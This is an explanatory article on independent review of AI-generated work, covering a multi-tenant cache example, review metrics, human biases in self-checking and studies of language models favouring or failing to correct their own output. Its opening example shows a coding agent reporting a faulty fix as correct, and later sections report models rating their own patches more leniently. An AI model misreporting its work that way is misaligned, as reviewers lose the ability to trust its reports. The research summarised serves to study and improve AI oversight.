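# Independent review of AI-generated work: when a reviewer who did not produce it catches more errors

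## What makes a reviewer independent?

In an independent review, someone who did not make a piece of work checks it for errors. Editors do this for manuscripts, referees for scientific papers, and programmers for one another's code. AI language models now write text and computer code faster than people can read it, and developers have begun to use models to check the work too. The *producer* is the person or model that made the work, and the *reviewer* is the person or model that checks it. The practice is based on the claim that a reviewer catches errors the producer would miss on a second look.

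UT Austin's lecture slides *Models should verify each other* give the example of a fault in a cache, which stores answers that a program has already worked out. The program files each answer under a label, called a key, so that it can look the answer up later instead of computing it again. The cache in the example serves several customers, or "tenants", of one service. The user tells an AI coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) that entries are leaking from one tenant to another, and asks it to fix the key. The agent edits the file, adds a test, runs all the tests, sees them pass and reports that the fix is correct. A reviewer then reads the change and finds that the key still lacks the tenant's number. If two tenants each have a user 7, the tenant that asks second gets the other's data.

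The agent could have learned a fair amount by checking again. Running the tests would expose a crash, a typing error or damage to anything the older tests cover. But suppose its new test stores data for user 7 of one tenant and user 12 of another, and confirms that the two stay separate. Because the user numbers differ, that test passes whether or not the key includes the tenant. If the agent assumed that no two people on the service share a user number, both the code and the test rely on that assumption, and rerunning the test can't show whether it is true.

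In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 code changes from three Python libraries and planted small faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. A language model then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version, and the researchers ran each test on both. Depending on the library, 41% to 70% of the tests passed on both versions, so they did not reveal the fault. Another 8% to 17% passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one. These tests had recorded the fault as expected behaviour and would fail once someone fixed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% detected the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code.

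The model in that study, Claude Haiku 4.5, was small and worked from the code, whereas the agent in the cache example at least knew that something was leaking. But in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites from language models caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the fault.

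### Scoring a review

Suppose a reviewer looks at 100 code changes, of which 20 contain one error each and 80 are sound. The reviewer rejects 18 changes, 12 faulty and 6 sound. *Recall*, the share of the errors present that a review finds, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. *Precision*, the share of the reviewer's findings that are real errors, is 12 out of 18, or 67%. The 8 faulty changes that the reviewer passed are *false acceptances*, and the 6 sound changes that the reviewer rejected are *false alarms*.

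Researchers often fold precision and recall into a single number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.63. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two, so a reviewer cannot score well by rejecting everything. That would raise recall to 100%, but precision would drop to 20% and F1 to 0.33. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, though often they are not equally important. A false alarm about the cache takes a programmer a few minutes to check, while a false acceptance shows one company's data to another.

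Computing any of these figures requires knowing which errors are present, so experimenters usually plant them. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work and counted any finding that matched none of the five as a false alarm. Reporting a real error that nobody planted therefore lowers a reviewer's measured precision, so precision figures from such experiments are probably too low.

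### Why the producer misses the error

A *blind spot* is a kind of error that a producer or reviewer regularly fails to notice. When both have the same blind spot, it is a *shared blind spot*, and the reviewer misses the same errors as the producer.

Blind spots have more than one cause. In *The Art of Software Testing*, Myers (2012) advised programmers to avoid testing their own programs and gave three reasons. Programmers do not really want to find errors in their own code. They know what the code should do, and may not recognise when it does something else. And if they have misunderstood the problem, they will probably carry that misunderstanding into the tests.

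Reluctance to look for errors comes from having a stake in the work, such as pride, a deadline or a promise to a customer. It can also come from *sunk-cost bias*, the tendency to stick with a course of action because of what has already been put into it. A programmer who has announced that a leak is fixed has a reason not to check the fix thoroughly.

Someone without that reluctance may still see what they intended instead of what is there. Myers compares this to writers proofreading their own text, in a passage quoted in the University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015). The programmer meant the key to tell tenants apart, so they read the line as if it does, even though the tenant's number is missing. An omission like this is especially easy to fill in from memory because nothing on the screen contradicts what the programmer remembers.

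A programmer can also miss an error out of ignorance. Someone who wrongly thinks that user numbers are unique across the whole service can read the key with full attention and no wish to defend it, and still find nothing wrong, because the key would be correct if that belief were true.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine pointing at the faulty line and asking the programmer what it does. A programmer who had been avoiding the matter or had read the line too quickly would see the problem at once. One who believes that user numbers are unique would describe the line accurately and see nothing wrong with it. That programmer would need to learn that each tenant numbers its users from 1.

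### The argument for an outsider

Set out in steps, the case for an independent reviewer is this:

1. A producer misses errors because of a stake in the work, because of an expectation of what the work contains, or because of something the producer does not know.
2. These causes still operate when the producer checks again, so the re-check tends to miss what the producer missed while making the work.
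3. A reviewer who did not make the work may lack the stake and the expectation.
4. A reviewer who knows different things may also lack the producer's ignorance.
5. The reviewer is competent enough to recognise the errors in question.

Therefore such a reviewer will find some errors that the producer's own re-check would miss.

Almost any outsider can be free of the producer's stake and expectations, but a reviewer also needs to know something the producer doesn't to catch errors that come from the producer's ignorance. A teammate who also thinks that user numbers are unique will approve the cache fix in good faith. A colleague who once set up a new tenant and saw its numbering start at 1 won't approve it, because they know that users in different tenants can have the same number.

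People who make the argument for AI agents tend to overlook this difference. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, another set of lecture slides, says that a fresh start is "not automatically smarter" but is valuable because it comes with no sunk cost, no earlier approval and no narrative to preserve. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent, Claude Code, recommends a fresh start for code review because the model "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". These advantages all concern the reviewer's stake or expectations, and none of them would give the reviewer the fact about user numbers.

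The conclusion is also only that the reviewer will find *some* errors the producer would miss, which is not the same as finding *more* errors. A stranger to the work might catch three faults that its maker overlooked and miss ten that the maker would have spotted, because the maker knows how the parts fit together. Myers granted that the original programmer is better at debugging, which means tracking down the cause of a known failure. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland raise a further doubt about whether an objective third party is likely to have an accurate idea of what the client wants. An independent reviewer knows less about the work, and whether the independence makes up for that depends on the reviewer's competence, which is why the argument needs the fifth premise.

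The slides on subagents from UT Austin give a rule of thumb that a review is worth commissioning when the probability of an independent find, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the cost of the review. With a one-in-twenty chance of catching a leak that would cost £100,000, a review is worth up to £5,000. According to the slides, that probability approaches zero if the second agent sees the same story and does the same work as the first.

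### What a language model carries into a review

A human reviewer has separate memory, knowledge and interests from the person who produced the work. A language model reviewer can have some of these without the others, so describing its independence requires three terms.

A *session* is one continuous conversation with a model. Its record holds the request, every action the model took with its tools, every result and every response, according to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*. The *context window* is all the text the model can draw on when it writes its next response. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory, distinct from the text used to train the model. Each message and response is added to the window and becomes part of the input for the next response. So when the agent in the cache example looks at its fix again, the text it is continuing includes its diagnosis,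 its test and the words "The fix is correct."

In *fresh-session review*, the same model checks the work in a new conversation, without the history of how the work was made. In *same-session review*, the model checks its work inside the conversation that produced it. Some information from earlier sessions can still reach a new one. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code loads standing project instructions and notes the agent saved earlier at the start of every session. If the agent mistakenly noted that user numbers are unique, that mistake carries over to the new session. The same guide describes subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for a particular job. They begin with a fresh context unless they are "forks", which receive a copy of the conversation so far. Starting a new session also doesn't change the model's training, so all sessions share whatever the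 model learned or failed to learn there.

The remaining term is the *conversational role*. A model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with markers showing which parts come from the user, which from the assistant (the model itself) and which are general instructions from the system (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). An experimenter can therefore present the same code as something the user pasted in or as something the model just wrote. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used this in *Self-Attribution Bias* to isolate a model's tendency to rate the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. This means that the layout of a conversation can by itself make a review less independent.

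### Ways of being separate

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four dimensions of independence. *Context independence* means the reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the work, so the review draws from P(findings | artifact) instead of P(findings | artifact, G), where the artifact is the finished work and G is the transcript of its production. *Temporal independence* means the review is a single pass, with no memory of earlier rounds. *Structural independence* means the reviewer is not subordinate to the producer and so has less reason to defer. *Model independence* means the reviewer is a different model, typically from a different developer, which makes the review a *cross-model review*. Song adds a modifier, *information restriction*, for a reviewer who receives the work but not the request that led to it.

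Different kinds of independence address different causes of missed errors. A reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation hasn't seen the promises and explanations that might create a stake or an expectation. Withholding earlier rounds of review likewise keeps the reviewer's own past verdicts from having that effect. Subordination matters because it can give reviewers a stake in work they didn't produce, as when a junior employee must contradict a manager. Errors caused by ignorance can be caught only by a reviewer with different knowledge, which a different model may or may not have. Song warns that model independence doesn't guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors.

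Reviewers can also differ in knowledge because they have different information. The classification has a gap here because it covers withholding information but not adding it. The cache reviewer needs additional information, such as the database layout that shows how each tenant numbers its users. With that file, a new session of the model that wrote the faulty key might catch the fault, while a different model without the file might not.

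In the earlier paper, Song presents fresh-session review as the human practice of having a different person check the work, with a different session in place of the person. Like a colleague, a fresh session lacks the context in which the work was produced, but it does not add the different knowledge a colleague would bring. In Song's own experiments, a fresh session did not clearly beat a single same-session check.

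A careless set-up can also undo a reviewer's independence. In an exercise from UT Austin's cache slides, students pick the most independent review of a change. In one option, a different model receives the producer's full transcript and is asked whether it agrees with the diagnosis, so it starts from the producer's account. In another, the reviewer silently repairs whatever it dislikes, so it becomes the producer of a repair that no one has reviewed.

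In practice, projects combine these kinds of separation. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering and relied on AI agents to write and review the code. The reviewing agents had no access to the development conversation, but they belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that they may have shared its blind spots. For difficult decisions, the operator could also send the same written brief to models from several companies, without showing any model the others' answers.

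## Why do people miss errors in their own work?

Myers gave those three reasons as advice to programmers. Psychologists have tested parts of his account in experiments where people invested money, proofread essays or solved logic puzzles. Only the proofreading experiments counted the errors people found and missed. The investment experiments measured how firmly people held to a decision, and the puzzle experiments measured whether they accepted an argument, so applying either result to reviewers requires a further inference.

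### Standing by a losing investment

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had business students make investment decisions, varying whether they were personally responsible for an earlier decision and whether it had paid off. Students who felt responsible for a failed choice then put more money into it than students whose choice had succeeded put into theirs. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. A programmer who has announced a fix and then hears that the leak is still there is in a similar position.

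The finding has not held up well. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for the effect of personal responsibility. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) came closer to the question of independent review. They asked whether a change of responsibility reduces the escalation that Staw described, and found mixed results.

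The evidence on money already spent is stronger. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that does the same thing and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining money to finish. Another 60 students read a version in which the airline had spent nothing and an employee was proposing the plane. Only 10 of them said they would go ahead.

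Everyone in this experiment was told about the better plane, so nobody could overlook the fault. Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among those who had already spent the money and 34 among those who had not. Past spending shifted the students' judgement by 7 points, but raised the share willing to pay from 17% to 85%. For the programmer with the faulty cache key, this suggests that having a stake in the code does more to reduce their willingness to act on bad news than to keep them from seeing it. It might also make them less willing to look for faults, but the experiment didn't test that.

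Arkes and Blumer then had students judge someone else's project by telling the same story about a company called Acme. 37 of 58 students said Acme should finish its plane, compared with 2 of 37 when Acme had spent nothing. The money already spent raised the share who said yes by 58 percentage points, compared with 69 points among students who imagined themselves as president. An outsider who knows what a project has cost seems to share most of the insider's reluctance to abandon it. In a different scenario, about ski trips, whether people had paid for the trips themselves made no detectable difference, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

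They thought the underlying motive was to avoid appearing wasteful. In another of their scenarios, the owner of a printing company can buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. It runs 50% faster than the owner's current press at about half the cost. When the owner had recently spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% of students would buy the press, compared with 53% when the owner had spent the $200,000 on a new press a week earlier. A programmer may be similarly reluctant to replace yesterday's code with a simpler version.

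Programmers and writers mostly invest effort, and the evidence on effort is less consistent. In *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026), people did mental arithmetic to advance imaginary projects, each with a stated chance of success. In both experiments, with 36 and 89 participants, people were more willing to work on a project if they had already worked on it. Bogdanov and colleagues note that earlier studies of effort gave largely inconsistent results, including a series of failed replications. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for a plainly better one. Most did, but 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of that effect came from people's general tendency to value what they own.

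### Reading what one meant to write

Proofreading experiments are much closer to review, because participants have to find errors. Daneman and Stainton (1993) had students spend 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. The researchers then added errors to the essays and told the students they had. One group proofread their own essays, and a second group proofread an unfamiliar essay by someone else. A third group read someone else's essay three times before proofreading the version with errors.

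*Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) reports that writers found 20% fewer errors in their own essays than students who had become familiar with someone else's essay. Those students found 7% more errors than students who had not seen the essay before, so the writers did about 13% worse than readers new to the text. Daneman and Stainton's explanation was that writers who have just finished a text read only some of the words and fill in the rest from memory.

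The 7% advantage is evidence against the idea that reviewers do better the less they know about the work. Other experiments also found that familiarity helps. In work from the 1980s that Burgoyne reviews, Levy had people read error-free short passages several times before proofreading versions with errors. They found about 10% more misspellings than people new to the passages, and worked faster. A later study by Levy and colleagues found the same advantage for real words in the wrong place, such as "sail" for "sale". Someone who already understands a passage can give more attention to the words and compare them with what the passage should mean.

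Burgoyne tried to reproduce the writers' disadvantage and largely failed. In the first of two experiments, a near-copy of Daneman and Stainton's, students found slightly *more* errors in their own essays than in other people's. Burgoyne suspected that they did not know their essays well enough for memory to get in the way. The second experiment therefore had half of the 100 students study the essay before they proofread it. Each essay contained 20 planted errors, and the students found these shares of them:

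| | No study beforehand | Studied beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Own essay | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| Someone else's essay | 85.6% | 88.8% |

The left-hand column shows the ordinary case, in which writers and strangers read the text without special preparation, and the two groups did equally well. Studying seems to have helped strangers and hurt writers, as Daneman and Stainton would predict. But even the widest gap, between the two groups that studied, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .051).

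Burgoyne also tracked the students' eyes. Writers who had studied their own essays paused on fewer points in the text than students who had studied someone else's (707 against 857) and finished sooner (163 seconds against 197). This fits the idea that people skim what they know too well. Writers who had not studied their essays read them about as thoroughly as strangers did. The risk of missing errors may therefore be greatest for someone who has just gone over their own work repeatedly, as a programmer does when debugging.

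Pooling both experiments, Burgoyne estimated the writers' disadvantage at 0.11 standard deviations. The margin of error ran from a disadvantage of 0.58 to an advantage of 0.35, so writers could have a substantial disadvantage or a moderate advantage. Reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.11 would take about 4,300 participants. Burgoyne tested 163 and noted that Daneman and Stainton had tested fewer.

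Another experiment goes against the claim that writers look less closely at their own words. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012) had 36 people write an essay, then search for a particular letter in their own essay and in another participant's. They missed the letter less often in their own. Searching for a letter is a narrower task than proofreading because it doesn't require judging whether a word is right. Still, if writers were filling in their own text from memory, they should have missed the letter more often there.

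The proofreading experiments are a limited guide to review, partly because the researchers planted the errors. Burgoyne avoided pairs such as "their" and "there" because students often confuse them and might not recognise the mistake. This helps isolate attention, but it excludes the errors writers make out of ignorance, where a second person with different knowledge should help most. Writers may also find a planted error easier to notice than one of their own, because it clashes with what they remember writing.

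The other limitation is that Burgoyne's study and Daneman and Stainton's study both compared a single reading by a writer with a single reading by someone else. In practice, the writer usually checks first and a reviewer then looks for the errors that remain. If the writer finds 17 of 20 errors, a stranger who is no better at proofreading may still find some of the other three, provided the two tend to miss different errors. A second reader could therefore be well worth having even where the table shows equal scores. The second reader could also add little, because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. All four of Burgoyne's groups missed more errors in small words such as "of" and "and" than in words such as "school".

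### Being lenient with one's own reasons

A producer who checks work also checks the reasoning behind it, such as the explanation of why a new cache key should stop the leak. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people judge their own reasoning without knowing it was theirs. The 237 participants answered five short logic puzzles and explained each answer in writing. They then saw the puzzles again, each with an answer and explanation attributed to another participant, and could change their minds.

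On one puzzle, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's, and a different answer as the participant's original one. Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed the swap. Of the rest, 56% rejected the explanation they had written a few minutes before. Those who hadn't noticed rejected 66% of their own explanations for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

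As reviewers, people rejected 66% of the explanations that supported wrong answers (recall), but they also rejected many that supported correct ones. Of the explanations they rejected, 70% supported wrong answers (precision). Rejecting at random would have given a precision of 59%, because 59% of all the explanations supported wrong answers, so people could tell good reasoning from bad, though not sharply.

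A second experiment, with 174 people, compared this with ordinary self-checking. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a justification and could revise the answer as they did so. Those who later missed the swap changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones, so having to justify an answer did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the same people were shown their own arguments as if they were someone else's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

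This is the most direct evidence that people hold their own reasoning to a lower standard, since the arguments and the judges were the same throughout. But the swap also showed anyone who had answered wrongly the correct answer, labelled as their own, next to the wrong answer and its explanation. Some may simply have recognised the right answer when they saw it. A code reviewer seldom has a correct version to compare with the faulty one. Participants who had originally answered correctly were also more likely to notice the swap, by 64% to 41% in the first experiment, so the results over-represent people who had found the puzzle hard.

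The swap also meant that people disagreed with the argument they were judging, and Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement made them careful. In their account, people examine an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whether or not they wrote it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a related experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their verdicts. If agreement does make people less careful, a colleague who already believes the cache is fixed may be almost as lenient with the explanation as the programmer who wrote it, while one who suspects that the leak is still there would read it much more critically.

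### Waiting, or disguising the author

If writers miss errors because the text is still fresh in their memory, they could set it aside for a while instead of finding a second person to check it. Daneman and Stainton had students proofread their own essays two weeks after writing them. The students then found as many errors as others who had familiarised themselves with someone else's essay. A long enough break may therefore remove the disadvantage of having written the text while keeping the advantage of knowing it, but the evidence is a single experiment, and Burgoyne could not reproduce its main effect.

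A person's stake in their work may also fade with time, but more slowly. Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned buyers of theatre season tickets to pay full price or receive one of two discounts. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and people with discounts used about 3.3. Over the last five plays, six to nine months after the purchase, the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the pattern is only suggestive.

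Few programmers can wait two weeks to fix a data leak, let alone six months. Waiting also doesn't teach them how the tenants number their users.

Knowing about a bias doesn't seem to protect people from it. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend and could use only one. The students were told they expected to enjoy the more expensive trip, which cost $100, less than the other. A third of 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among students who had never taken economics.

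Changing how one reads is quicker. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) describes an experiment in which people looked for wrong words and grammatical slips that spelling and grammar checkers tend to miss. They did far better reading aloud than reading silently. A deliberately hard-to-read font, which might make a text look unfamiliar, did not give the same benefit. The experiment did not compare writers with outsiders, so it can't show whether reading aloud makes up for having no second reader.

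People find it harder to hide from themselves that they wrote something. Trouche and colleagues had to deceive their participants to do it, and about half said afterwards that they had noticed, even though the explanations were short and the session took about ten minutes. A programmer would recognise a week's work far more easily. Like a delay, a disguise also gives the producer no new information.

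## Do AI models defend their own work as people do?

The UT Austin slides on subagents recommend a fresh start partly because it has no sunk cost, which assumes that a model in the middle of a job has some. A language model has no money or reputation at stake, but it learned to write from people who do, and it could have picked up their habit of defending their own work.

### Good money after bad

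*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on a version of Staw's investment task. The model plays a finance executive at a company with two divisions, one of which has received $10 million. Five years later in the scenario, it is told how that division has done and splits another $20 million between the two. The model had chosen the first division to fund in half of the 2,000 runs, and a predecessor had chosen it in the rest.

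When the division had done badly, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the original choice and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Staw reported the opposite pattern in people, though the difference here is small. A division that had done well received about $14 million either way.

Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two other set-ups. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In a role-play, the model gave 69% of the money to the failing division when it played an executive who had championed that division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and had a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for.

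Neither result is strong evidence. The figures for the discussions are inconsistent: the average share going to one division is 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other, yet 0.49 overall, which is impossible for two groups of almost equal size. The role-play had no comparison group without the pressures, and its prompt included an instruction to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, so a model that was only playing its assigned part would produce the same result.

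Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Bose gave the model a description of a project with poor prospects, with or without a sentence about what had already been spent, and asked whether to continue. The sentence made no difference in nine of twelve conditions and changed the share of runs that continued by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points.

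The twelve conditions varied the story, the personality given to the model, and whether the prompt named the experiment. In another of Bose's tests, on conformity, gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer in 83% of trials when told it was taking part in a replication of a famous experiment. It never did so without that information. Naming an experiment can therefore lead this model to reproduce a well-known finding, but naming the sunk-cost experiment did not produce a sunk-cost effect.

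In Barkett and colleagues' main experiment, the model made the first decision itself, so the comparison isolates the effect of responsibility. The model answered in dollars, so even a slight bias toward its earlier choice could show up. Bose's model only read about past spending and then chose between continuing and abandoning, and the prompts stated that abandoning was more cost-effective. Arkes and Blumer's students also knew that the rival plane was better, and most would still have finished theirs, so comparing Bose's model with people is reasonable. But a programmer or model checking a fix is seldom told that the fix is bad.

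Each experiment used one model. Bose cites a broader set of tests on eight models that also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects. But in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), one model matched people's persistence in a game designed to study sunk costs, in which players can stick with a goal or drop it. The human data were public, though, and the model may have trained on them.

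### Ten steps down the wrong path

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents a task to carry out, which is closer to debugging a program than an investment story is. The agents searched small collections of invented documents to answer questions such as which organisation the curator of a certain event had founded. One trail of documents led to the answer and another led nowhere. Before an agent started, Xiao and Yu filled its record with ten searches along the useless trail, as if it had already made them. For comparison, other runs began with ten unrelated searches, matched in length, or with no history. The agent then had 12 actions to find the right trail.

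Eight of nine models switched to the right trail less often after the dead-end searches than after the unrelated ones. For seven of them, the difference was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points (15 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol). The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of runs after the unrelated searches and 23.5% after the dead-end searches.

Work on a failing approach made the agents less likely to leave it, which looks like sunk-cost bias. But Xiao and Yu also gave agents a written summary of the dead-end searches, described either as the agent's own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching between the two descriptions in any of ten models. For Qwen3-Next, estimated switching was lower when the work was described as someone else's.

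The agents' persistence therefore doesn't seem to depend on believing that the work is theirs. A simpler explanation is that a model tends to continue in the direction of the text in its context, whoever wrote it. If so, an agent that has spent an hour looking for the cache leak in the wrong file may keep looking there, and so may a new agent that inherits its notes.

### An answer left in view

The text in front of a model often includes its own earlier conclusion. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They could hide the conclusion from the model because it has no memory outside the conversation. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message then invited it to change its answer, usually after giving advice from a fictional model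 and stating that model's accuracy. In some runs Gemma's first answer stayed visible, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of runs when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden were due to chance, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. The result is therefore better evidence that seeing an earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it than that hiding the answer makes the model reconsider.

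The models also gave more weight to advice that contradicted them than the adviser's stated accuracy justified. A model may repeat a mistake until someone objects, but give up a correct answer just as readily when challenged.

### Early work on self-correction and self-preference

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on self-correction. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that asking a model to correct itself, without outside information about whether it was right, often failed to improve its accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Tyen and colleagues reported the same year that models could repair an error once told where it was, but could not find it themselves.

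Other studies found that models grading answers favoured their own. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and linked this ability to how strongly a model favours its own text. Wataoka and colleagues proposed instead that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is.

Part of this preference may be deserved, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more than a similarly wrong answer from another model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that almost 90% of measured self-preference came from judges' uncertainty about hard questions.

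Other recent results suggest that the preference is real. In one comparison on medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference was stronger for answers the judge recognised as its own. Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because the judge's own answers differ from other models' answers in quality and style. Experiments can avoid that problem by keeping the text identical and changing only its apparent author.

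### The same error in someone else's mouth

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In the first version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the second, the user only asks the question, and Tsui begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. The problems ranged from sums like this one to multi-step mathematics.

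Tsui measured how much less often a model recovered from an error in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (share correct with the error in the model's turn ÷ share correct with the error in the user's turn)

Tsui measured models' blind spot for their own errors, which is the proportional drop in correct answers when an error is the model's instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in 28 when it is the model's, has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%, and the figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. The models could correct these errors, because they did so when the errors came from the user.

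Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. A typical example in the data commonly used to teach models to follow instructions contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". People write polished answers, which contain few examples of someone correcting a mistake partway through. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training one model further on 5,306 worked examples, many with corrections, reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models, which train on long worked solutions full of corrections, had little or no blind spot.

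Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, one Llama and one Qwen. As a model reads, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Tsui compared those numbers at the end of the planted error when the error was in the model's turn and when it was in the user's, then averaged the difference over many examples. Tsui calls this average a *conversational-role direction*. Subtracting it while a model processed an error in its own turn made the model more likely to correct the error. Subtracting a random direction of the same size mostly did not. A direction calculated from one set of problems also worked on others, so it seems to represent something about the role rather than a particular sum.

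Adding "Wait" barely moved the models along this direction, so it must work some other way. The design also can't separate the speaker's role from the text's position in the conversation, so Tsui describes the finding as an effect of role, not authorship.

Tsui warns that the 64.5% reflects planted errors and does not estimate how often models miss their own errors in use. The experiment also did not ask the models to check anything. A model can correct a user's wrong statement in its reply, but to correct its own it would have to interrupt the sentence it is continuing. The experiment therefore measured unprompted self-correction rather than the ability to review work when asked.

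Chen and colleagues planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and then told the model to audit that reasoning. In the baseline condition, the wrong step appeared only in the reasoning. In the other conditions, an exact copy also appeared in a user message, in a tool's output, or in a block of stored notes labelled as memory. The audit request was the same in every condition.

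They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, in 12 combinations of model and puzzle type. In 10 of the 12, at least one of the outside roles significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when a copy appeared as memory. Repetition alone explained little of this, since a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. General warnings didn't work. Qwen2.5-72B found 17% of the errors when told to audit its reasoning, but only 3% when told that its previous thoughts might contain errors.

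These rates count only errors that the model explicitly pointed out. The share of correct final answers did not change significantly, because a model often worked out the right value without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. That is good enough for an arithmetic problem, but in a code review the programmer needs to know where the fault is.

In a separate test, the role did affect final answers. Chen and colleagues took arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and planted a wrong claim. The model adopted the claim in about 83% of cases when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and in at most 3.3% when it came from outside. Telling the model to treat the outside claim as true raised the 3.3% to 70%.

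Chen and colleagues used only 30 problems per combination and chose problems on which the model had already failed to correct itself unprompted, so the gains apply to hard cases. Their study and Tsui's planted only wrong claims, so they measure how often models catch errors but not how often they reject correct claims. In Trouche and colleagues' experiment, people rejected more of their own wrong arguments when they thought someone else had written them, but they also rejected many of the right ones. Models might do the same, since Kumaran and colleagues found that disagreement sways them too easily.

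### Models rating their own code

Khullar and colleagues used both right and wrong work, and their task was much closer to code review. They gave models real problems from open-source software and asked for a patch, a change to the code that should fix the problem. The model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. Each project's own tests determined whether the patch actually worked. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude models, and compared three layouts:

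- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's earlier response, and the user then asks for a rating.
- New context: the patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the model wrote it.

Models tended to rate the same patch higher in the first two layouts than in a new context. If every rating rose by the same amount, a developer could compensate by setting a higher pass mark. The higher ratings are a problem only if they make it harder to tell good patches from bad ones.

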